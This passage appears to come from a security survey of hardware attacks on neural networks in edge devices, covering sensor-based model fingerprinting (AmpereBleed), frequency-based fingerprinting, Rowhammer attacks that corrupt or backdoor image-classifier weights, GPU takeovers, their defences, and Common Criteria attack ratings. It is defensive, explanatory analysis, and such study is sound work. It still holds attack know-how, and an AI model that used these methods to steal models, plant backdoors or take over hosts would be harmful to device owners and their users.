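Because a monitor cannot react before the first fault, the victim also needs a way to handle errors. Nassar and colleagues suggest running three copies of a calculation and taking a majority vote, or returning to a saved state after an alarm. *Fault Recovery from Multi-Tenant FPGA Voltage Attacks* (Moini, Kansagara and colleagues, 2023) also addresses recovery. For a neural network, the simplest recovery method would be to discard any answer computed during an alarm, reload the weights and process the input again. This would add little work if alarms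 were rare, but an attacker who could trigger them at will could keep the network from ever finishing.

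## Reading a board's own current sensors from an ordinary program

Attacks through a shared FPGA power supply require a tenant to place a circuit beside the victim's, which the main cloud providers do not allow. The attack in *AmpereBleed* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needs no such circuit. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the Arm processor in the same chip and reads the board's built-in current sensors, so the attack works even when the victim has the whole FPGA to itself. On AMD's ZCU102 board, it identified with 99.7% accuracy which of 39 known neural networks the FPGA was running.

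### Why boards have current sensors, and who can read them

Manufacturers add current sensors so that engineers can see how much power each part of a board uses, spot faults and prevent overloads. A sensor measures the voltage across a small resistor in the supply line and divides it by the resistance to get the current. For example, 5 amperes through a 2-milliohm resistor produces 10 millivolts. The ZCU102 has 18 of these sensors, including separate ones for the FPGA's logic, the memory and two parts of the processor. Seven other AMD boards that Zhang and colleagues list have between 14 and 22 each.

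Linux makes the readings available through its hardware monitoring system, hwmon. Any program can normally read them without administrator rights, so a simple monitoring tool can warn of an overload without permission to change anything else on the device.

The sensor on the ZCU102's FPGA supply reports average current in steps of 1 milliampere and updates every 35 milliseconds by default. An administrator can set the interval to between 2 and 2,253 milliseconds, according to the Linux kernel documentation, but the attacker has to accept the default. At that rate, the sensor updates far more slowly than those a co-tenant can build.

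### Why a steady voltage does not hide the work

Better regulators and separate supplies weaken the voltage drops that a co-tenant's sensor detects, but they do not weaken a direct measurement of current. The power that a circuit draws is

P = V·I

where V is the voltage and I the current. When the circuit does more work, P rises, and a regulator that keeps V constant has to supply more current. Giving each tenant a separate supply could even help this attacker by keeping other tenants' noise out of the reading.

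Zhang and colleagues tested this by filling the FPGA with 160,000 small power-wasting circuits and switching them on a thousand at a time. Each group raised the measured current by about 40 steps. The board also reports power, but in steps of 25 milliwatts, so each group raised the power reading by only one or two steps. The voltage reading barely moved even with all the circuits running.

They also report that the current reading varied 261 times as much as the count from a ring oscillator. That figure compares numbers of steps, so it is a poor measure of how much an attacker can learn. The ring oscillators followed the load almost as closely as the current reading did, with a correlation of −0.996 compared with 0.999, and an attacker can read them much more often.

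### How a slow sensor can reveal fast events

A single calculation lasts nanoseconds and disappears in a 35-millisecond average. Quéré, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *HOMARD*, explain that repetition brings it back. If an event draws an extra current ΔI for a time d, and happens n times while the sensor averages over a time T, the reading rises by

n·ΔI·d / T

In an invented example, an event draws an extra 50 milliamperes for 10 nanoseconds. One event raises a 35-millisecond reading by about 0.00001 milliamperes, too little for the sensor to show. A million events during the same reading raise it by 14 milliamperes. Neural networks repeat the same kinds of calculation many times for every input, so each network can produce a characteristic average current.

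### Telling 39 networks apart

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues targeted AMD's ready-made neural network accelerator, whose design AMD encrypts. They took 39 image-recognition networks from AMD's library, including versions of MobileNet, ResNet and VGG. They first recorded the sensors while each network ran, and trained a classifier on the labelled recordings. In the attack, they sent images to an unidentified network, recorded the sensors for up to five seconds, or about 140 readings, and let the classifier choose one of the 39.

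| Reading | Accuracy after 1 second | Accuracy after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA current | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| FPGA power | 92.9% | 98.9% |
| Memory current | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Current of the main processor cores | 82.3% | 83.7% |
| Current of the processor's low-power section | 42.9% | 55.7% |
| FPGA voltage | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Random guess | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The memory sensor revealed almost as much as the FPGA sensor, because different networks move different amounts of data. Hiding only the FPGA readings would therefore give little protection.

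The test conditions favoured the attacker. The training and test recordings came from the same board, so the 99.7% does not measure how well a classifier trained on one board would work on another. The victim ran one network repeatedly for the whole recording, and the spying program had a processor core to itself. A camera that also used its FPGA to compress video and ran its network only when something moved would produce a less regular signal.

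### Why choosing from a list is much easier than copying a model

Identifying one of 39 equally likely networks yields log₂ 39, or about 5.3, bits of information. The weights of EfficientNet-B0, the network used in the BarraCUDA attack on Jetson boards, take up about 42 million bits when stored as 8-bit numbers. The classifier reveals nothing about those weights, so it would give the same answer for two companies that trained the same architecture on completely different data.

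The classifier can also only output one of the 39 networks on its list, even if a developer has added or removed layers, although an attacker might notice that its confidence was lower than usual. To recover an unfamiliar architecture, an attacker would have to work out its layers and their settings, as in the earlier attack with ring oscillators. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe DeepTheft, an attack that infers architectures from the power use of CPUs. Inferring an architecture from the ZCU102's sensors would be difficult, because a small network can often process a whole image during a single reading.

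Exact values can be recovered even with slow sensors. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Quéré and colleagues recovered 63 of 64 secret bytes from memory in 19 hours, using correlation power analysis on the board's own current readings. They had installed privileged code that repeatedly loaded the same secret alongside data they chose. At that rate, recovering 5.3 million 8-bit weights would take about 180 years.

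Zhang and colleagues' other experiment has a similar limit. They used the FPGA's current to tell apart 17 RSA encryption keys, each 1,024 bits long, by the number of ones they contained, which differed in steps of 64. About 95% of random keys of that length have between 480 and 544 ones, so an attacker would have to distinguish much closer values. Even the exact number would give only about 6 bits of information about a typical key. Zhang and colleagues say that knowing this number can greatly reduce a brute-force search, but removing 6 bits out of 1,024 would still leave the search hopeless without some other weakness.

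Knowing the architecture is more useful as a step towards another attack, such as BarraCUDA's extraction of weights.

### Whether the attacker's position is realistic

AmpereBleed's attacker gets a program onto the board through malware or a malicious software update. This is more plausible today than renting half of an FPGA, because many edge devices already run software from several companies. But if other programs can read the model file, or the malicious program has administrator rights, the attacker has the simpler option of copying the model, including its weights. Reading the sensors is therefore worthwhile mainly on a device that keeps its programs properly separated.

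The attacker must also have recordings of every candidate network running on the same kind of board. They could make these for the 39 networks in the experiment by buying a ZCU102 for about $3,200 and downloading AMD's library.

The attack works only if the victim's board has current sensors. All eight boards that Zhang and colleagues list are development boards, sold to engineers for between $3,234 and $32,394. They argue that the attack is practical partly because Subaru has sold over a million vehicles containing chips of this kind. But the sensors, which the paper calls "on-chip", are separate parts on the circuit board, so a car with such a chip may not have them. Malan, Peluso and colleagues (2023) note in *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* that current sensors are common on development kits but often absent from production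 boards. They give no figures, so the share of products with readable sensors is unknown.

Experiments by Quéré and colleagues suggest that the problem is somewhat wider. Besides the ZCU102, they read memory current on a Jetson TX2 and a Raspberry Pi 5, both of which people build into finished products. On the Raspberry Pi 5, the measurement comes from the chip that manages the board's power supplies. The board needs that chip to run, so a manufacturer can't leave it out to save money as it could an extra sensor. Many phones, however, keep such readings from ordinary apps or combine several supplies into one figure.

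### Using the processor's speed instead

Malan and colleagues looked for a signal that an attacker could read without current sensors. Most processors raise their clock frequency and voltage when they are busy, and Linux lets any program read the clock frequency. An attacker might try to recognise a network from how the frequency changes while the network runs.

This did not work when the researchers sent requests without a break. On a Jetson TX2, three networks of very different sizes all pushed the processor to its top speed, so their recordings looked alike. The researchers therefore added pauses between requests. The share of time that the processor is busy is then roughly

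U = t_busy / (t_busy + t_pause)

With a pause of 10 milliseconds, a network that takes 20 milliseconds keeps the processor busy 67% of the time, while one that takes 60 milliseconds keeps it busy 86% of the time. If Linux raises the frequency whenever the busy percentage exceeds 80%, only the 60-millisecond network triggers an increase. The higher frequency shortens each calculation, which changes the busy percentage again, and over many requests each network settles into its own pattern.

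The attack identified which of 12 networks was running with an average accuracy of 98.7% on a Raspberry Pi 4 and 92.4% on the Jetson TX2. Accuracy was lowest, at 83.5%, under a Jetson policy that updated the frequency only every 300 milliseconds. The same policy gave 99.7% on the Raspberry Pi, where updates came every 10 milliseconds. Most mistakes confused similar networks, and the correct network was among the top two guesses at least 97% of the time.

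| | AmpereBleed | Processor frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network runs | AMD's accelerator on an FPGA | An ordinary Arm processor |
| Access | A program on the board, and queries to the network | A program on the board, and queries with controlled pauses |
| Prior knowledge | A list that includes the victim's network | A list that includes the victim's network |
| Preparation | Recordings of every candidate on the same kind of board | The same, repeated for each frequency policy |
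| Equipment | The board's current sensors | None |
| Result | The right one of 39 networks, 99.7% of the time | The right one of 12 networks, 98.7% or 92.4% of the time |

The frequency attack therefore avoids only one of AmpereBleed's assumptions, and it adds the assumption that the attacker can control when requests arrive. It also targets a network that runs on the processor. If the network ran on an accelerator, the processor would mostly prepare and pass on data, so its frequency would probably reveal less. It might still reveal something, since the current drawn by the ZCU102's main processor cores was enough to identify the accelerator's network 83.7% of the time.

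An operator could remove this signal by fixing the processor's frequency, but this would waste energy or slow down answers. Re-evaluating the frequency less often might also help, though probably not much, given the 83.5% result.

### Restricting access to the readings

Zhang and colleagues suggest letting only privileged users read the sensors. This would stop their attack, but it would also break monitoring tools that run without administrator rights, and older devices would need updates that they may never get. Quéré and colleagues also recommend this restriction as the main practical defence, but they point out that an attacker with administrator rights could still use the sensors to spy on a trusted execution environment.

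Manufacturers and Linux developers have disagreed about such restrictions since 2020, when researchers published PLATYPUS, an attack that recovered encryption keys through the energy counters in Intel processors. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-12912* (2020) records that AMD limited access to its processors' energy readings to privileged users. A few months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2021-1071* (2021) listed open access to power readings on several Jetson boards as a medium-severity vulnerability in older versions of NVIDIA's software. *Platypus* (2022), a notice from Ampere Computing, a server processor maker unconnected with AmpereBleed, gives the same medium rating to readings that one tenant could use against another, a problem the company fixed in firmware.

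Guenter Roeck, who maintains hwmon, the Linux hardware monitoring subsystem, removed AMD's energy driver from Linux, arguing that "unprivileged read access is the whole point of hardware monitoring attributes" (Roeck, 2021, *hwmon*). AMD had already rejected a compromise that would have limited and randomised the readings.

In *hwmon*, Malwade (2022) then proposed on NVIDIA's behalf that Linux let only administrators read the type of sensor used on Jetson boards. Roeck rejected the change. Monitoring programs would need administrator rights, and Roeck thought attackers would just target those programs instead. Roeck also asked for proof that the readings were accurate enough to help an attacker, because those of most chips are not.

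AmpereBleed has since provided that proof for the ZCU102's sensors. Quéré and colleagues did so for the sensor type in Malwade's proposal, using the readings on a Jetson TX2 to work out how the board spreads data across its memory chips. Roeck's other objection is still reasonable, but Linux can also give a named group of users permission to read a file without making them administrators. This helps only if the group is small. On the Raspberry Pi 5, ordinary desktop users belong by default to a group that can read the sensors.

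Malwade's change would have hidden the sensors' overload alarms as well as their measurements. Restricting only the measurements would preserve one of the sensors' main uses while giving an attacker very little useful information.

AMD responds publicly to some academic attacks on its FPGAs, as in *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, but it does not appear to have published a bulletin on AmpereBleed. There is also no sign that Linux was changed in response to AmpereBleed. In 2026 experiments, Quéré and colleagues found that any program could still read the ZCU102's memory sensor. They reported their attack to Raspberry Pi's manufacturer in June 2026 and were still contacting other companies when they published it in October.

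### Coarser and slower readings

Another option Roeck suggested to NVIDIA was to make the readings too coarse to be useful in an attack. AmpereBleed's results with power readings give some idea of how coarse they would have to be. The power readings change in steps of 25 milliwatts, or about 29 milliamperes at 0.85 volts, so they are roughly 30 times coarser than the readings of current. With them, the attack could separate the 17 encryption keys into only five groups, but it still identified the right neural network 98.9% of the time. Large networks differ so much in power use that only much coarser steps would hide which one is running.

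Rounding also works less well on a noisy signal. If the true current lies between two steps, noise pushes some readings up and others down, and an attacker can estimate the value by averaging the readings. An attacker can also use averaging to reduce the effect of random noise added by the operator.

Updating the sensors less often would hide brief changes in current. At the longest interval Linux allows, an attacker would need more than five minutes to collect as many readings as AmpereBleed collected in five seconds. But each reading would still show the average current accurately, which may be enough to tell a small network from a large one. Zhang and colleagues did not test longer intervals, but their one-second recordings, with only about 28 readings, already gave 98.0% accuracy, so an operator would probably have to slow the updates a great deal.

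Engineers often want faster readings. Schwenk (2026), in *hwmon*, proposed letting users of a related family of sensors set the update interval in microseconds, because the shortest intervals the hardware supports are below one millisecond. Faster readings help engineers find brief overloads, but they would also give more detail to a spying program that could read them.

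## Flipping bits in memory shared by processors and GPUs

By reading its own memory very rapidly, an ordinary program can change another program's data, including a neural network's weights. This attack, known as Rowhammer, needs no equipment and no FPGA. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) used it to plant a backdoor in networks running on the GPU inside an Intel processor, from a program that had no access to that GPU.

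### How reading one row changes another

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. Reading a bit opens its whole row, which makes a little charge leak from cells in nearby rows. The memory restores the charge by refreshing every row many times a second, so an attacker can flip a bit only by opening a neighbouring row often enough between two refreshes.

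Bits flip after fewer openings in newer memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites minimums of 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones and edge boards.

Many memory chips now track the rows that programs open most and refresh their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers also open many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the rows beside the victim's data. Decoys leave fewer openings for those rows, so the number of bit flips depends heavily on how the attacker divides openings between the two.

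The vulnerable cells differ between chips, even those of the same model, so an attacker has to test the victim's own memory. Practising on another board of the same model, which works for many side-channel attacks, would not show where the victim's bits flip.

### What one flip does to a weight

A signed 8-bit weight with bits b₇ to b₀ has the value

v = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀

The weight 5 is 00000101 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, a change of 128 steps. If each step represents 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change the 5 to 4, only one step.

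Most of the vulnerable cells flip in only one direction. A cell that flips from 0 to 1 can change an 8-bit weight from 5 to −123 by setting its top bit, but it can't affect the top bit of a negative weight, which is already 1. An attacker who wants a particular change needs a cell that is in the right position and flips in the right direction.

### Why an integrated GPU is easier to reach

A separate graphics card has its own memory. The computer copies the model onto the card, and a program that hammers the computer's main memory can't reach that copy. An integrated GPU uses the same memory as the processor. To save time and space, it can read the weights from where the processor loaded them instead of copying them. Any program that can disturb that part of memory can then change what the GPU computes.

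Jetson boards also have integrated GPUs that share the processor's memory. *Does Orin support ECC?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, includes a device report that lists both properties for an Orin board.

Wang and colleagues tested one computer, with an Intel Core i7-8700 desktop processor and 8 GB of DDR4 memory, and left Jetson boards and AMD processors with integrated GPUs to future work. A Jetson has an Arm processor, low-power memory and different software for running models, so the attack would need new measurements and probably a new way to place the weights. Rowhammer can work on low-power memory, since an earlier attack, Grand Pwning Unit, flipped bits in phones.

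### From bit flips to a backdoor

Random bit flips mostly damage a model, but a backdoored model has to work normally until the trigger appears. In the fault-activated backdoors described earlier, the trigger was an electrical fault. Here, the bit flips create the backdoor, and the trigger is a small pattern in an image.

The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker tests the victim's memory to find which bits flip reliably.
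2. They work out which parts of the model to place over those bits so that the flips will create a backdoor.
3. As the victim loads the model, the attacking program pauses it and makes Linux reload the chosen parts at the vulnerable locations.
4. It pauses the victim again just before the first image, hammers the neighbouring rows and lets the victim continue.

The researchers used networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. The last column shows how often an image with the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer.

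| Network | Weight format | Bits flipped | Normal accuracy, before and after | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% → 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% → 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% → 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 359 | 91.3% → 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 496 | 93.3% → 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% → 85.1% | 88.7% |

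These counts include every bit that flips in the chosen memory, whether or not it helps the backdoor, so they are not the minimum needed. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack, OneFlip, that needed one flip for some 32-bit models. Even 1,701 flips are few for the larger ResNet-50, whose weights occupy about 776 million bits.

The backdoor was well hidden in the 8-bit VGG-16, which lost only half a percentage point of accuracy. The 32-bit ResNet-50 lost 11 points, a drop its owner could notice by testing the model on a few hundred labelled photographs.

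### How much access the attack assumes

The attacker runs a separate program on the victim's computer, without access to the GPU. They know the public model and the software that runs it. They can also read the model file, test the memory in advance, detect which stage of loading the victim has reached, and pause the victim's program.

The last of these assumptions is demanding, because a Linux program without administrator rights can normally pause only programs that run under the same user account. Two tenants who distrust each other would usually have separate accounts. The experiment therefore fits a malicious component installed alongside the victim's software better than a stranger renting time on the same machine. The memory test also identifies weak cells by their physical addresses, which Linux normally hides from ordinary programs.

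An attacker with this much access might be able to replace the model file instead. But Rowhammer leaves the file intact, so a check of the file on disk would find nothing wrong. The attacker must also get the trigger into a later image. That is easy if they can send images to the model, but the experiment does not show that the trigger would work as an object placed in front of a camera.

### Checking the weights in memory

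Wang and colleagues propose calculating a digest of the weights after the model has loaded. The digest is a short value that changes if any bit of the weights changes. The software compares it with that of a clean copy and does not run the model if the two differ. This took 2.4 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 206 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-50.

The weights stay in the same memory while the model runs, so a single check misses flips that happen later. Repeating the ResNet-50 check every minute would take about 0.3% of the processor's time, but at the same speed, each check of a 4-gigabyte language model would take about 35 seconds.

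### Three attacks on graphics cards

A group at the University of Toronto has attacked graphics cards that have their own memory, using a program that runs on the GPU itself and hammers that memory.

*GPUHammer* hammered four sections of memory on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, for 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped. Two of these flips could hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight, which would turn 0.5 into 32,768. One such flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to below 0.1%.

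The researchers moved the victim's weights to a new random position up to 50 times and reported the worst result, but eight attempts were usually enough. The attacker did not need to know the weights. Ruining a network is much easier than creating a backdoor, because almost any greatly enlarged weight will do it. Power-induced corruption of weights on shared FPGAs had a similar effect, but the attacker had to search for sensitive targets.

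*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacked the same model of card through its page tables, which translate the addresses each program uses into physical locations in memory. By flipping a bit in their own program's table, the researchers could read and change everything in the card's memory. They copied weights from a running language model, whereas recovering a few hundred weights from a Jetson's emissions took days. They also recovered a secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

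In another attack, the researchers changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library on the card, which reduced the accuracy of five networks from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. A check of the weights would not detect this attack because it leaves them unchanged. The researchers also used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to gain administrator control of the host computer, which required only a malicious program on the GPU and no second tenant.

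*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that opens the memory rows beside the victim's data more often and decoy rows less often. The attack caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, and cut the time needed to take over a computer through an A6000 from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

| | BridgeHammer | GPUHammer | GPUBreach | GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
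| Hardware | Desktop processor with an integrated GPU | RTX A6000 | RTX A6000 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 |
| Edge device | No | No | No | No |
| Sharing in the experiment | Two programs shared main memory, but only the victim used the GPU | Two programs took turns on the GPU | Two programs took turns for key theft; the takeover needed only one user | The takeover needed only one user |
| Prior knowledge | The model, its software and the vulnerable bits | The memory layout and vulnerable bits | The same, plus how the driver places page tables | Similar to GPUBreach |
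| Equipment | None | None | None | None |
| Main result | A backdoor | Ruined accuracy | Access to all GPU memory and control of the host | Control of the host despite error correction |

None of these attacks affected a real customer, because the researchers controlled both programs whenever an attack involved two. But GPUHammer cites real NVIDIA and Google products that let several users' programs take turns on one GPU while their data stay in its memory.

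The results also do not apply to every GPU. GPUHammer found no flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or an A100 data-centre card, and GPUThor found none on several other models. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA said something similar about cards with other types of memory. A different pattern of row openings might still cause flips on these cards, as the increase from GPUHammer to GPUThor suggests.

### What error correction can and cannot fix

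Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that reveal when other bits have changed. The kind on these cards can correct one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two. A simple code with the same limits stores each bit four times, so a 0 becomes 0000.

| Flipped bits | Stored copies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Correct it to 0000 |
| 2 | 0011 | Report an error, because 0 and 1 are equally likely |
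| 3 | 0111 | "Correct" it to 1111, which is wrong |

Real ECC has much lower overhead. On the A6000, it appears to use one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. GPUHammer found that turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. ECC would have stopped the paper's attack, which caused only single-bit flips.

GPUThor causes so many bit flips that several sometimes fall in the same block. With ECC on, an A6000 had 94 errors that it detected but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering. Each one stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. In one case, the ECC "corrected" a triple flip to a wrong value without reporting a serious error.

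Attackers could use some detected errors to take control of the host, not just to crash the card. The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, and the takeover needed less than one. This worked only when the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. The undetected triple flip allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on.

ECC still slowed the attacker, who needed about four days to find suitable flips instead of less than a minute. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000. They could not turn on ECC on the other three cards, which were rented.

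ECC would probably stop BridgeHammer in its published form. Its flips averaged between 2.5 and 6.9 per 4-kilobyte page of the model. ECC for a processor's memory usually protects blocks of 8 bytes, and a page contains 512 of them. If seven flips fall at random, the chance that any two share a block is only about

(7 × 6 / 2) / 512 = 4%

The memory would correct nearly all the flips, so the backdoor would lose most of the changes it depends on. An attacker could look for memory where flips cluster, but would have far fewer locations to choose from.

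### Memory partitioning

Rowhammer works between nearby memory rows, so keeping different users' data far apart can prevent it. On data-centre cards, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each user separate memory channels. GPUHammer states that this prevents the attacker and victim from having data in the same memory bank, but GPUBreach lists the feature's effect on its page-table attack as unknown.

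That protection may not apply to the Jetson Thor, whose GPU instances use the same physical memory. Nobody has published a Rowhammer test of this arrangement. Dividing the GPU would also do little against an attack like BridgeHammer, which hammers memory from the processor. The operating system would also have to separate each program's memory or avoid using vulnerable locations. GPUBreach suggests that the driver keep GPU page tables away from ordinary data.

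### Advice that many edge boards cannot follow

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC and noted that the risk depends on the memory chip, platform, design and settings (The Hacker News, 2025). Sims reports that Jetson was among the product lines covered by that advice (*Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*).

Most Jetson Orin owners can't follow that advice. A reply in *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, says that only the industrial version of the AGX Orin supports ECC for its main memory. NVIDIA advertises ECC on that version as protection for data in harsh environments.

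NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026, after GPUThor. According to OSG (2026), a research-computing network, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence. A sudden rise in corrected errors may reveal an attack, but GPUThor found that the card's error counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

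An edge board without ECC has no corrected errors to count. Its operator can still check the weights in memory at regular intervals and run each supplier's software under a separate account, which would normally prevent one program from pausing another.

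## How evaluators choose and rate an attacker

Evaluators of edge accelerators have to decide which attackers a product should resist. An attacker may have an oscilloscope and ten free days, or only a program that reads a sensor for five seconds. The choice depends on whether the evaluators want to know the worst that could happen or the risk in a particular place.

### The worst case and the likely case

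In a worst-case evaluation, researchers give the attacker every reasonable advantage to find out whether the hardware leaks at all. Alhalawani and colleagues did this on the Raspberry Pi 5 by fixing the processor's clock frequency and adding a trigger signal. If an attack fails under these conditions, it will probably also fail when the attacker has fewer advantages. If it succeeds, designers learn which part of the chip to protect.

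A deployment evaluation estimates the risk where people will use the device. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual of an international scheme for certifying IT products, gives the example of an attack that needs two weeks beside a system in an area that guards regularly patrol. An evaluator can treat that attack as impossible there. BarraCUDA needed ten days to collect its traces from a Jetson Nano, so the same argument might rule it out in a well-guarded factory. The argument does not work if attackers can reach the product over a network, or if nobody knows where customers will put it, as with most cameras sold to the public.

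Confusing the two kinds of evaluation leads to mistakes. One is to treat the 97.2% accuracy on the Raspberry Pi 5 as the chance that a stranger in a clinic could read a patient's conversation. Another is to conclude from a failed attack on a busy board in an office that the chip would withstand an attack in a laboratory.

### Scoring the effort of an attack

Common Criteria evaluators rate an attack by adding up points for five factors. More points mean that the attack takes more effort.

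| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 17 for six months, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical information |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult access |
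| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke types |

Elapsed time covers everything from finding the weakness to carrying out the attack. "Easy" access means less than a day with fewer than ten copies of the product, and "moderate" means less than a month with fewer than a hundred. Power analysis tools count as specialised equipment.

The total shows how capable an attacker has to be: Basic (0 to 9 points), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) or beyond High (25 or more). A product certified at the top level of vulnerability analysis must resist every attack that scores 24 or less. At the next level down, the limit is 19.

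These points come from the 2022 manual. The newest edition of the matching international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), lists updated terminology and evaluation tasks among its main changes, but no new points.

An attack counts against a product only if it breaks a security requirement that the developer has claimed to meet. If the developer never claimed to hide a network's architecture, the product does not fail the evaluation because a program can identify that architecture.

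### Two illustrative ratings

The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from a formal evaluation. The first attacker has taken a Jetson Orin Nano from a customer's site and can feed it known images and measure its emissions, as in BarraCUDA. The second already has a program running on an AMD board and reads the board's current sensors, as in AmpereBleed.

| | Captured Jetson | Current sensors |
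|---|---|---|
| Goal | Weights of the first layer | Which of 39 known networks is running |
| Elapsed time | Up to three months: 10 | Up to two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **24 (High)** | **6 (Basic)** |

If both developers had promised to keep this information secret, the Jetson would fail only at the top level of analysis, while the AMD board would fail at every level. The sensor attack reveals only about 5 bits of information, but the score doesn't account for how much damage an attack does, only how hard it is.

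The Jetson score depends heavily on judgement. The total would fall to 18, or Moderate, if the attacker could reproduce the method in a month, and rise to 26, beyond High, if the work needed experts in two separate fields. Common Criteria acknowledges that the point values "are not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them for different technologies.

The rating also depends on the attacker's goal. When an experiment reveals part of a key, the evaluator has to consider how an attacker would get the rest. By the same rule, a rating of 24 points for extracting a neural network's first layer cannot serve as the rating for stealing the whole model. Nobody has published a method for extracting all the weights of a deep network from a Jetson's emissions, so an evaluator would have no complete attack to rate.

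The sensor score doesn't include the effort of getting the program onto the board. If the attacker has to break in first, the evaluator should rate the break-in and the sensor reading as one attack. Rating a combined attack can be difficult, according to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a presentation to an industry group that sets standards for secure chips. It describes an attack on Qualcomm's trusted execution environment that combined four flaws. Each was fairly easy to find and exploit by itself, but an attacker needed all four to take control.

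### Preparation that makes later attacks cheap

Common Criteria's general method gives the whole attack one score, but smartcard evaluators score it in two parts. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, calls these parts identification and exploitation. Identification covers developing the attack, showing that it works and producing step-by-step instructions. Exploitation covers the effort a different attacker would need to follow those instructions on another card.

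The final smartcard score adds both parts, but scoring them separately shows how much easier the two illustrative attacks become for a less skilled attacker once someone publishes the instructions. On the Jetson, collecting the traces, aligning them and analysing 316 weights takes about three days, so the points for time fall from 10 to 1. Expertise falls from 6 to 3, and the total drops from 24 to 12. For the sensors, a layman could run the finished program in seconds, so the total drops from 6 to 1.

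If preparation takes a time P and each attack takes a time A, the average time per device for n devices is

P/n + A

The sensor attack takes two weeks to prepare, which is about 20 minutes per device when spread over 1,000 devices, plus five seconds of readings on each. The Jetson attack takes three months to prepare, which is nine days per board when spread over ten boards, plus three days of work on each. An attack that needs possession of each device therefore takes much longer to repeat on many devices than one that runs as software.

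Preparing an attack on one device helps only if the results apply to the next. ENISA assumes that the instructions for a fault attack include the right time and place to disturb the chip. Such instructions would be of little use against the Neural Compute Stick if its sensitive locations differ between units. A Rowhammer attacker also has to search each victim's memory separately.

The smartcard method also gives up to nine points if the attacker needs an "open sample", a device with known secrets to practise on. Open samples of bank cards are hard to get because the manufacturer controls them. Anyone can buy a Jetson and load it with weights they choose, so this barrier hardly exists for weight theft.

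A product's rating can also fall without any change to the product. ENISA stops counting the work of inventing a new type of attack after a date that certification bodies agree on. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as something new to consider when estimating how long it takes to find and exploit a software flaw. An agent that did this well would reduce the points for both time and expertise.

### Ratings for vehicles and connected products

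ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for road vehicle cybersecurity, lets manufacturers use the same five factors but reverses the scale, so an easy attack gets a high feasibility rating. Manufacturers then combine this rating with the possible harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy to estimate the risk. This would give a more balanced picture of the two example attacks, since reading the sensors is very feasible but does little direct harm, while extracting weights is less feasible but could do more.

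PSA Certified (2024), a scheme for chips in connected devices, rates attacks by the elapsed time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment they require. SESIP, GlobalPlatform's scheme for the hardware and software platforms inside such devices, has five levels and bases its vulnerability analysis on Common Criteria. The factors are therefore similar across these schemes, but the scores may not be comparable. If the easiest successful attack on a product scores 20, the product resists Moderate attackers on Common Criteria's general scale, but only Basic ones on the smartcard scale.

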